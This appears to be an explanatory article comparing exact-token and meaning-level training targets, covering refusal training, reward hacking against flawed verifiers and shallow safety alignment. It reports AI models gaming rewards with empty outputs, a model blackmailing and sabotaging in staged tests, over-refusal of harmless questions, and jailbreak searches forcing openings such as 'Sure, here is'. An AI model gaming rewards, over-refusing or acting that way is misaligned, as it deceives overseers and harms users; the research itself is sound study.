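# Token-level and meaning-level training targets in AI alignment

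## Exact-token targets and meaning-level targets

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it by adjusting it to improve a target, which is a number computed from the model's probabilities or outputs. Work on AI alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, uses two kinds of target. An exact-token target rewards the model for producing one specific text, or one specific opening, chosen in advance. A meaning-level target rewards any text that meets a condition on what it says or does, regardless of wording. For example, to stop a chatbot from giving out bomb-making instructions, a developer can train it to reproduce the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", or can reward every reply that contains no such instructions.

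Training covers only a small part of what users will type, so developers need behaviour that carries over to requests unlike the training examples. They also need a target that a model cannot score well on while doing something they did not want. Exact-token and meaning-level targets may differ in both respects, and most of the evidence comes from refusal training, reward modelling, steering vectors and red-teaming.

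### How the methods work

A model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In next-token prediction, it uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text, which is the first formula in the RLHF Book's *Definitions*. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the specified tokens. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

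Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this kind of training on example responses that show how an assistant should answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes SFT as the stage that teaches a model formatting and the basics of following instructions.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For code or mathematics, the score can come from a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Most requests can't be checked this way, so developers use a reward model trained on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. *Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) gives the usual loss as −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where r is the reward model's score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and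 1. The loss falls as the better response's score rises relative to the worse one's.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The simplest version is SFT on ordinary instruction data with some harmful prompts and refusals mixed in. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that refusals need to make up only around 5% of the training set, which is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

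As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to those activations to change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers commonly find the vector by taking the activations on texts that show a behaviour and subtracting the activations on texts that lack it.

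Red-teaming means attacking a model to find prompts that make it misbehave. Human testers do some of this by hand, and automated methods search through large numbers of candidate prompts. An automated search needs a score for how close each prompt comes to causing misbehavior, so it also requires a choice of target, even though the model's weights stay fixed.

### The two definitions

Take a prompt x and a chosen text y*. The exact-token target is to minimize

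−log p(y*|x)

where p(y*|x) is the probability that the model gives to y* as its response. At each position the model predicts the next token of y* from the earlier tokens of y*, never from words it wrote itself. The meaning-level target is to maximize

E[J(x, y)], with y drawn from p(·|x)

that is, the average score J over responses that the model itself produces. Developers usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so that the pursuit of a high score does not carry the model too far from where it started.

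In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrite the SFT gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) as an RL gradient. A sampled response y scores 1 if it is exactly the target response y* and 0 otherwise, and each sample is weighted by 1/p(y|x). This works because the model produces y* with probability p(y*|x), which the weight cancels. In this form, both targets are expected scores, and they differ in how many responses count as right.

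That is a helpful way to see the relation, but it leaves out whose text the model learns from. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes that even after the rewriting, a model trained with SFT still learns from contexts that somebody else wrote. An experiment that compares ordinary SFT with ordinary RL therefore changes both what counts as success and whose text the model learns from at the same time, and much of the evidence on this subject has that problem.

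Training can improve a model on one target while making it worse on the other. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write code, once with SFT on reference solutions and once with RL that rewarded any program passing all its tests. They measured accuracy and the cross-entropy loss on unseen reference solutions, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting their exact tokens. In the best results for each method, SFT lowered the loss from 0.338 to 0.289 and left accuracy at 48%, while RL raised the loss to 0.774 and accuracy to 53.5%.

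### Three ways to make meaning measurable

A program can directly check whether two strings are identical, but not whether they mean the same thing, so every meaning-level target relies on a proxy for meaning.

The most common approach is to sample responses and have a judge score each one. The judge may be a reward model, a language model with instructions on what to look for, or, where answers are right or wrong, a verifier. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model to decide whether responses to harmless questions were real answers or half-refusals. The model's verdicts agreed with people's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

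Even a good judge gives only its own estimate of meaning, and training pushes the model towards whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes. Lambert likewise calls reward models proxies for the true objective. A judge that works well in one setting may also work poorly in another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic of two filters for choosing training examples about ethical dilemmas. The company's own preference model gave worse results than a language model prompted to look for the misbehaviour in question. The paper attributes this to the preference model being poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like in such situations.

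**A set of equivalent wordings.** Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens* that ordinary training counts "mother" as an error wherever the text has "mom". One remedy is to list the acceptable alternatives. For the sentence "this sticker can be placed here", Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, accept "attached", "put" and "installed" as well as "placed". Their loss is the negative logarithm of the set's total probability. Suppose a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.1 and "attached" and "put" 0.2 each. The cross-entropy loss on "placed" is 2.3, while the loss on these three words as a set is 0.69. Shifting probability from "attached" to "placed" lowers the cross-entropy loss but does not change the set loss.

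Iyer and colleagues average the logarithms of the separate probabilities instead of taking the logarithm of their sum. This average is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the set, and the formula heavily penalizes a model that always writes "attached". It is therefore closer to several exact-token targets at once than to a target for which wording makes no difference.

There is decent evidence that the summed version teaches something about meaning. Across nine models of one to eight billion parameters, it brought internal representations closer to human judgments of sentence similarity than ordinary training on the same data did. It also beat training on random word sets of the same size, so the gain probably didn't come from noise in the target. However, the method applied only to nouns, verbs and adjectives that are a single token, about 24% of the text. The programs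 that built the word sets also make errors. For example, the synonyms that Iyer and colleagues list for "cake" include "pie" and "cookie".

Whole sentences need a different procedure. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) describes one from Kuhn and colleagues (2023): sample many outputs, group those that share a meaning, and add up the probabilities within each group. This again requires a judge to decide which outputs share a meaning.

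**Activations.** The third stand-in is the model's internal state. Jelassi and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the starting model and run both the reference answer and samples from the model being trained through it. They record the frozen copy's activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. They reward samples that bring the average activations closer to those of the reference, and add a term that penalizes similarity among the samples. The method needs no verifier or human preferences. On the coding task it reached 54.8% accuracy, against 48.3% for SFT and 53.5% for RL.

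It is less clear whether meaning explains the gain. When the researchers replaced the frozen copy with a network with random weights, results got only modestly worse. A random network has learned nothing about language, so some of the benefit probably has another source, perhaps training on the model's own outputs. The approach also still relies on a single reference answer. A correct solution that uses a different method may produce different activations and score badly, while two texts that differ in one crucial word may produce similar activations.

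### Both forms of target in four methods

| Method | Exact-token form | Meaning-level form |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | SFT on a written refusal for each harmful prompt | RL in which a judge rewards any reply that withholds the harmful help |
| Reward modelling | A score for matching the words of a reference answer; in the strict form, 1 for an identical text and 0 otherwise | A score from a model trained on human preferences, so that differently worded answers can do equally well |
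| Steering vectors | A direction taken from the activations at one answer token, or chosen to make that token more probable | A direction taken from activations averaged over whole responses that do and do not show the behaviour |
| Red-teaming | A search for prompts that make a fixed opening, such as "Sure, here is", as probable as possible | A search for prompts whose sampled replies a judge rates as harmful |

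Some of these cells fit their column better than others. Word-overlap scores are a softer kind of exact-token target because they give partial credit. A steering vector averaged over whole responses still depends on their wording, and counts as meaning-level only to the extent that averaging removes the wording's influence.

### Rewards for single tokens

Several RL methods give every token its own reward but are not exact-token training, though their names suggest it. A reward model normally gives one score at the end of a response, which provides little information about which words were responsible for it. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide that score among the parts of the response. They blank out various combinations of parts, measure how the reward model's score changes when each part is restored, and average the changes. The result is each part's Shapley value, a game-theory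 measure used to divide the proceeds of joint work.

The shares add up to the original score, so every finished response earns the same total as before. Cao and colleagues prove that a model that is optimal under the divided reward is also optimal under the undivided one. The individual shares may be rough, because a reward model trained on complete responses has to score text with parts missing, but these errors affect how fast the model learns and not which response is best.

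Other methods divide the score differently. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one that estimates each token's contribution from the reward model's activations, and *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates it from gradients. In *Token-level Accept or Reject*, a small network accepts or rejects each candidate token, but the system still receives its reward for quality only when the response is complete.

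If a reward model gives two wordings of the same answer the same score, both receive the same total reward, however finely the method divides it. Under an exact-token target, only one of them is y*, and the other receives no reward.

### The loss and the text are separate choices

SFT on responses that explain their reasons still uses an exact-token target. The loss, −log p(y*|x), scores the model on reproducing the explanation word for word. This training can look like a meaning-level method because an explanation conveys much more than a stock refusal, but only the content of y* differs.

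Kutasov and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in staged scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of them. SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that led the assistant to also discuss the ethics of its choice, and they removed those instructions before training. Training on the best of these sets with the same loss lowered the rate to about 3%.

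Kim and Kim ran a more controlled comparison by editing one set of 256 refusals and keeping every training setting fixed. Some versions had only the stock refusal statement, some only the rationale, and some both. They measured how often the model answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one test set, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of these questions after training on the statement and rationale together, 48% after the statement alone, and 71% after the rationale alone. Compliance with harmful requests stayed low, though it rose from 2% to 6% with the rationale alone on one of the two harmful sets.

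The order of the text seems to matter as well as the richness of its meaning. In the same experiment, moving the refusal statement from the beginning of the response to the end, with the rest nearly unchanged, raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 60%, even though the meaning stayed the same. A model trained with an exact-token loss learns the order of the words too, which fits the idea that a trained refusal can depend on its opening words alone.

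Using RL does not by itself make a target meaning-level. Jelassi and colleagues applied RL to translation with BLEU as the reward. BLEU counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, so the reward measured wording even though the model learned from its own outputs.

### Generalization and gaming

Generalization is how well trained behaviour holds on inputs unlike those in the training set. To show it, a study needs test inputs that differ from the training inputs in a stated way, and a comparison with the same model before training. Jelassi and colleagues trained only on Python and then tested in eight other programming languages. SFT lowered accuracy from the untrained model's 50.6% to 46.5%, while matching activations raised it to 52.4%. A model that refuses everything will pass any test made up only of harmful prompts, so a test of refusals must also check that the model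 answers harmless questions that resemble them.

Training on data that closely resembles the test can make generalization look better than it is. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios built to resemble their test lowered the misbehaviour rate on the test but not on separate automated audits. Training on 3 million tokens of examples in which the assistant advised users on their own dilemmas worked as well on the test as training on about 85 million tokens of the look-alike scenarios, and worked better on a broader assessment. Researchers at Anthropic think part of the difficulty is that many principles fit the same demonstrations, and a low loss does not show which one the model learned.

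Gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the score on a target without achieving what the target was meant to measure. The evidence for it is a score that rises while an independent measure of the real aim stays flat or falls. In a mild case from the translation experiment, the model trained by RL with BLEU as the reward scored higher than the SFT model on BLEU (0.176 to 0.160) but lower on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality (0.697 to 0.717). Both models scored higher than the untrained model on both measures, so the RL model had learned to translate better and had also learned something specific to BLEU.

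Gaming and poor generalization can produce the same bad result on a new test. A careful reader can tell them apart by checking the model's outputs on the training prompts. If those outputs score well but the reader finds them bad, the model has gamed the target. If they are good and only the outputs on new prompts are bad, the behaviour has failed to generalize.

An exact-token target that specifies a complete response is hard to game, because the only way to lower −log p(y*|x) is to make y* more probable. The model may memorize y* and learn nothing else, but that is a failure to generalize rather than gaming. A target that specifies only the opening is easier to game. A model can begin with "Sure, here is" and then write something harmless, or begin with "I'm sorry" and then give the harmful instructions anyway, and each response still matches the target for its opening.

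## What the mathematics predicts for each kind of target

### What a low token loss guarantees

The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The correct meaning therefore has probability 0.9.

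If y* is a complete text with the right meaning, it is one of the terms in that sum. The other terms can't be negative, so

P(right meaning) ≥ p(y*)

The token loss is −log p(y*), so the probability of the right meaning is at least e^(−loss). A loss of 0.1 guarantees a probability of at least 0.905, and a loss of zero guarantees the right meaning. The bound also holds for averages over many prompts, because the average of e^(−loss) is at least e^(−average loss).

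The guarantee is weak for long responses. If a model gives each token of a 200-token refusal a probability of 0.95, the loss per token is only 0.05, but the loss for the whole text is about 10.3 and the guaranteed probability is about 0.00004. A model with a high loss may still get the meaning right. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that training on likelihood can give a model good coverage even when its cross-entropy is too large to guarantee anything. Good coverage means, roughly, that the model seldom gives a response far less probability than the training data does, so repeated sampling has a fair chance of finding a good one.

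The bound also leaves out every other acceptable wording. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed that this is a problem in multiple-choice tests, where the probability of one answer can be split between "computer" and "PC", so that a wrong answer scores highest. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the split as P(any synonym) − P(the listed answer), summed over the answer choices. It reports that moving more probability onto the listed answers does not reliably make the model choose the right one.

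The same can happen in refusal training. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.75, using three wordings, and training doubles the probability of the first wording and removes the other two.

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First refusal wording (y*) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Second refusal wording | 0.25 | 0 |
| Third refusal wording | 0.20 | 0 |
| All refusals | 0.75 | 0.60 |
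| Harmful answers | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Token loss, −log p(y*) | 1.20 | 0.51 |

The loss has more than halved, but the model now gives harmful answers 40% of the time, up from 25%. The bound still holds, because it guaranteed only that the probability of a refusal was at least 0.30 before training and at least 0.60 afterwards, and the actual probability fell from 0.75 to 0.60. Refusals are certain to have become more common only once p(y*) exceeds their original total probability of 0.75, which requires a loss below 0.29.

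This shows what can happen while the loss falls, but real training may not behave this way. In the simplest model of training, each possible response has its own adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A training step on y* raises the score of y* and lowers every other score in proportion to that response's current probability. If we start from the table's first column and count the harmful answers as one response, a step of size 1 would raise the probability of a refusal from 0.75 to 0.83.

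The total probability of refusing can fall even in this simple setup if the developer picks a wording that the model rarely uses. Suppose y* starts at 0.05, the model's most common refusal at 0.70 and a harmful answer at 0.25. The most common refusal is the most probable alternative to y*, so its score drops most. After one step of size 1, the token loss falls from 3.00 to 1.65, but the total probability of refusing also falls, from 0.75 to 0.71. It recovers if training continues, since y* eventually gets nearly all the probability. In a real network all responses share the same weights, so the outcome is harder to predict, and the case in the table is also possible.

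### Targets that specify only an opening

The bound requires y* to be a complete response, including the special token that ends it. Without that token, even a full refusal sentence is only the beginning of a response.

The probability of an opening is the total probability of everything that can follow it, good and bad. The most that can be said is

P(right meaning) ≥ p(opening) × P(right meaning | opening)

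Training on the opening raises the first factor, the probability of the opening, but puts no direct pressure on the second, the probability that a refusal follows it. A model could therefore open every response with an apology and never refuse. If a model opens with an apology half the time and refuses in 90% of those responses, the probability that it apologizes and then refuses is 0.45. If training raises the probability of the apology to 0.95 but the model now refuses in only 40% of those responses, the combined probability falls to 0.38.

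### From copying a text to rewarding a meaning

The update used in RL, called the policy gradient, follows from the meaning-level target in two steps. The average score is the sum over all responses of p(y|x) J(x, y). Only p depends on the model's weights, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. Therefore

∇E[J(x, y)] = Σ J(x, y) ∇p(y|x) = E[J(x, y) ∇log p(y|x)]

with y drawn from the model. The term ∇log p(y|x) is exactly the update that SFT would make if y were the text to copy. RL with a judge is therefore cross-entropy training on the model's own samples, with each sample weighted by its score. Replace those samples with one fixed text y*, give it a reward of 1, and the formula becomes ∇log p(y*|x), which is SFT.

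RL algorithms usually subtract the average reward for the prompt from each response's reward, and the difference is called the advantage. A response that scores below average has a negative advantage, so training makes it less probable. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes SFT as training with the advantage fixed at 1. SFT has no responses marked as bad, so it makes bad responses less probable only because the probabilities have to add up to 1. For the same reason, it also makes other good wordings less probable.

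Another difference is that SFT maximizes the logarithm of a probability, while RL maximizes the probability itself. A developer can make this choice separately from deciding how many texts count as right. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out a third combination, which maximizes the logarithm of the probability of any correct answer.

| What counts as right | Maximize the probability | Maximize its logarithm |
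|---|---|---|
| Only y* | RL with an exact-match reward | SFT |
| Any text with the right meaning | RL with a perfect judge | Maximum likelihood RL |

Taking the logarithm of the success probability multiplies each prompt's gradient by one over that probability. A prompt the model gets right 1% of the time receives a weight of 100, and one it gets right half the time receives a weight of 2. The paper proves that the resulting gradient is the average of ∇log p over only the model's correct samples, so maximum likelihood RL amounts to SFT on those samples. To approximate this gradient, a developer computes an ordinary RL update but divides by the number of correct samples instead of the total number of samples.

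Wu and colleagues tested the opposite change with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by that token's probability. This removes the extra weight that the logarithm gives to improbable tokens. Like SFT, the method still counts only the reference text as right. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks by 15.7 points, while SFT raised it by 2.1. Some of the advantage that researchers credit to RL may therefore come from how it weights examples rather than from accepting more than one answer.

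In the RL formula, a response that the model never samples contributes nothing. If a model refuses a certain request only once in 10,000 tries, a judge that rewards refusals will almost never have one to reward. SFT avoids this limitation because the developer supplies the text.

### What a flawed judge rewards

So far the judge has been perfect. Now suppose it accepts 80% of good answers, chosen at random, and also accepts one particular wrong answer every time, the empty string. A model that always gives good answers has an average score of 0.8. If it returns the empty string with probability a and a good answer otherwise, its average score is

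0.8(1 − a) + a = 0.8 + 0.2a

This is highest when a = 1, so the best policy (the model's way of choosing its outputs) under this judge is to return an empty string every time. The judge might still do well in an ordinary accuracy test, because a test set is unlikely to include empty strings.

The judge's false rejections matter here as well as its false acceptance of the empty string. If the judge accepted every good answer, good answers and the empty string would tie at 1. They would also tie if the only good answers it rejected shared a recognizable format, since the model could learn to avoid that format.

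In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) summarize a judge's errors with Youden's index, which is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model of RL, training eventually removes the wrong answers if the index is above zero, and noise in the judge only slows this down. If the index is below zero, the wrong answers take over. They saw the same switch when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards.

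The index is hard to apply because it depends on which wrong answers are counted. For a judge that accepts 5% of the model's ordinary mistakes, the index is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, which predicts success. If the same judge always accepts the empty string and that is the only wrong answer counted, the index is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which predicts collapse. Training can move the model from making ordinary mistakes to giving empty answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an arithmetic verifier. They found that random errors mostly delayed learning, while wrongly accepting any answer with a certain keyword could ruin it, even when the initial error rate was low. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, draw the same conclusion from 58 studies, including one in which half the runs on a set of mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty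 outputs.

Still, training does not always find the policy that a judge would reward most. A model has to sample the empty string before the judge can reward it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could predict the first loophole a model exploited by multiplying how often the model produced each loophole by how often the judge accepted it. Each of their runs drew 76,800 responses, so a model that returned the empty string once in a million tries would probably never return it during a run.

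A KL penalty also helps. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β). Suppose the model starts out giving good answers half the time and the empty string once in a million. Under the best policy, the empty string becomes more likely than the good answers only if β is below about 0.015. A stronger penalty protects against this loophole but also holds back improvements the developer wants.

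### When gaming occurs, and what audits can correct

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) provides the most complete theory of this problem so far. RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from a verifier. The theory assumes that the verifier never changes and that training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. It also assumes that the verifier, unlike the judge in the example, accepts every correct response, so its only mistakes are accepted errors, meaning wrong responses that pass.

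Under these assumptions, a correct response and an accepted error earn the same reward. The reward gives the model no reason to prefer either, and what happens depends on the path that training takes. Let A be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then A(1 − q). The paper proves that a run will contain a period in which reward rises while correctness falls exactly when, at some moment,

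A × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of A)

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted responses is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses. For example, if A rises from 0.50 to 0.52 while q rises from 0.30 to 0.34, the reward improves but correctness falls from 0.350 to 0.343.

Whether q grows depends on hack bias and leakage. Accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they are, so training reinforces them more strongly as their share rises. Moya and colleagues call this hack bias. Leakage occurs when the change in weights that favours correct responses over rejected ones also shifts the balance between accepted errors and correct responses. This shift may favour accepted errors, but if it favours correct responses, it can outweigh hack bias and make q shrink. In the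 simple softmax model with one response of each kind, q grows exactly when accepted errors are already more common than correct responses.

The starting point mattered in their simulations too. When half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness fell throughout. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it rose along with the reward. A developer who checked only the early part of the 30% run would have concluded that training was going well.

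The theory's results on detection are more discouraging. Two worlds can have the same verifier even if every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so it samples the same responses, makes the same updates and leaves the same records in both. A monitor working from those records alone therefore can't tell the two worlds apart. Similarly, no method that relies on them can guarantee to make errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer, because a change that does this in one world does the opposite in another. This applies to KL penalties and other limits on how far the model moves.

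These are limits on guarantees, and they stop applying once someone has information about the task that the verifier lacks. A developer who saw thousands of accepted empty strings would know at once that something had gone wrong. The paper formalizes this kind of information as audits, which are true correctness labels for some of the accepted responses.

Its method, projected audit correction, starts from the change in weights that would make the audited errors less probable. It then removes the part that would affect how fast the overall acceptance rate grows. Since accepted responses are either correct or errors, any probability that the correction takes from errors goes to correct responses. The paper proves that errors become rarer and correct responses more common if the audits cover every error the model produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's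 reward. Partial audits can also work if suppressing the audited errors tends to suppress the others.

Audits worked well in a small language-model experiment. The model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. After ordinary RL, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. However, the researchers had planted the loophole and had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples exploited it. Real loopholes are usually rarer at the start and more varied, so a random audit would be less likely to catch them.

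The theorem doesn't cover the judge that accepts 80% of good answers, because that judge also rejects some correct ones. With such a judge, total correctness can fall even as accepted errors become rarer, if the model stops giving correct responses that the judge was rejecting. This example is still easy to repair because the judge accepts only one wrong string. One audit is enough to find it, and once the developer blocks it, the best policy is to give good answers.

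### Does a better score always mean a better outcome?

Here, an objective is consistent if a better score always means a higher probability of a response with the right meaning. The closest idea in the literature is an "unhackable" reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a reward that never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. That definition is slightly weaker than consistency because it allows ties.

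An exact-token target fails this test, as the refusal table shows. A perfect score still guarantees a perfect outcome if y* is complete and correct, but not if y* is only an opening phrase. A meaning-level target with a perfect judge passes, since its score is the outcome. It also passes if the judge's mistakes are random, meaning that the judge accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones regardless of what the answers say. The average score is then b + (a − b)P(right meaning), which rises with the outcome whenever a is greater than b.

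Real judges make mistakes that depend on the text, so the rewards they give are likely to be hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model can vary its probabilities freely, even within a small range, the only unhackable rewards are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. Even a mild preference about style can therefore make a reward hackable. Suppose a judge gives 1 to a correct answer in bullet points, 0.9 to a correct answer in plain prose and 0 to a wrong answer. A model that uses bullet points and is wrong 5% of the time scores 0.95 on average, which is higher than the 0.9 scored by a model that always answers correctly in prose.

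The theorem also covers exact-token targets, because p(y*) is the average of a reward that is 1 for y* and 0 for everything else. Averaging log-probabilities over several prompts adds another inconsistency, because the model with the better average can give fewer correct answers. A model that is right half the time on each of two prompts has an average log-probability of −0.69. A model that is always right on one and right 10% of the time on the other has a worse average, −1.15, even though it gives more correct answers overall.

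Nearly every practical objective fails this test, so it is of limited use for choosing between them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), call the requirement too restrictive and propose a weaker definition based on how well the two rewards correlate. Skalse and colleagues themselves point out that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. They also show that useful unhackable rewards exist when there are only finitely many policies to compare, as when a developer picks one of ten saved versions of a model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that this theorem needs to be correct.

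It seems more informative to compare when each target goes wrong during training. With a complete and correct y*, problems can occur only partway through training, and they disappear as the loss approaches zero. A flawed judge may not cause problems until late, because a bad policy can get the highest score. Khalaf and colleagues study a related case in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), where a developer leaves the weights alone and uses a flawed reward to choose among a model's outputs. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, as the developer chooses more aggressively, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. If it peaks, a developer who can measure the true reward on a small sample can find the peak and stop there.

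## Measurements of refusal inside trained models

The mathematics does not determine how much of a refusal a model learns. Researchers have studied this by comparing models token by token before and after safety training, and by tracing which parts of the network produce a refusal.

### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. In its tests on 330 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and one of Google's Gemma models began 96.7% with "I am unable".

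They then tested the base versions of these models, which had learned to predict text but had received no safety training. GPT-4 judged whether the outputs were harmful. The Llama base model produced harmful output for 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model for 85.4%. When the researchers started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rates fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. Four other refusal openings reduced the rates less, to between 5.4% and 16.4% for Llama and between 2.7% and 14.1% for Gemma.

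When a response began with the best of these openings, the Llama base model already stayed harmless about 98% of the time, so safety training could achieve a lot just by making that opening more common. If the model began 96% of its responses with those words and was otherwise unchanged, at least 94% would be harmless.

Harmless output is not always a refusal. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which presents a method for making models safer during generation, notes that judges correctly rate incoherent or repetitive output as harmless. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of responses that a judge rated harmless was about 34 percentage points higher than the share containing a standard refusal phrase. The paper also reports that some models wrote a refusal phrase and then gave the harmful content.

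### Measuring the change at each token

To see where safety training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence at each position in a response. Both versions of a model read the same request x and the same first k − 1 tokens of a response y, and each then assigns a probability to every possible next token v. The divergence at position k is

Σ p_trained(v | x, y<k) log [p_trained(v | x, y<k) / p_base(v | x, y<k)]

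where the sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose the base model gives a refusing first word a probability of 0.20 and the safety-trained model gives it 0.95, and count all other words as one alternative. The divergence is then about 1.34. At a later position where the two models give some word 0.25 and 0.30, it is only about 0.006.

This test used harmful answers written by another model. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so after several tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

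KL divergence measures how much two models differ but doesn't show what the differences are. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favoured more than the trained model did were mostly punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. The most common was the end-of-text marker. They compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of release rather than safety training.

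A high divergence on harmful requests is weak evidence of safety training unless the divergence on harmless requests is lower, because training a model to chat changes how it writes about everything. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B with its instruction-trained version and found a divergence of 23.4 on benign prompts and 18.9 on adversarial ones.

Qi and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives better evidence about cause. Further training on an ordinary task can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations, its rate of harmful output rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training with a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged changes to later ones, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well (50.1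 against 51.7). This is good evidence that the early tokens mattered for that model. Gemma's harmful rate hardly rose under ordinary training, from 1.8% to 2.0%, so the penalty had little to prevent.

### Why training stops at the opening

The probability of an answer is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, so a model can make a whole harmful answer improbable by making its first token improbable. Standard SFT and RL don't do much to train the model beyond that. People who write SFT examples don't naturally start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. In RL, a model that almost always opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one.

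The training signal from a refusal also shrinks as the refusal goes on. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tendency of language models to continue a text in the way it began. A base model gives "I" a low probability as the first word of a reply to a harmful request, but gives the words that follow in the refusal much higher probabilities. Cross-entropy training raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The increase is therefore proportional to 0.95 for a token with probability 0.05, but to only 0.02 for one with probability 0.98.

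The paper proves that if the base model is nearly certain of every token after some point in the response, those later tokens contribute little to the gradient, even over many small training steps. The proof covers SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Real models are less certain than the theorem requires. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next refusal token rose sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues count values around 0.5 as high. At 0.5, training still pushes a token's probability up with half the maximum strength, so the effect probably weakens the signal from later tokens but doesn't remove it.

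Bach and colleagues explain this somewhat differently, arguing that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction, while the signal to later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. The two explanations differ on the effect of a surprising word late in a refusal, which should still produce a large update if predictability is what matters.

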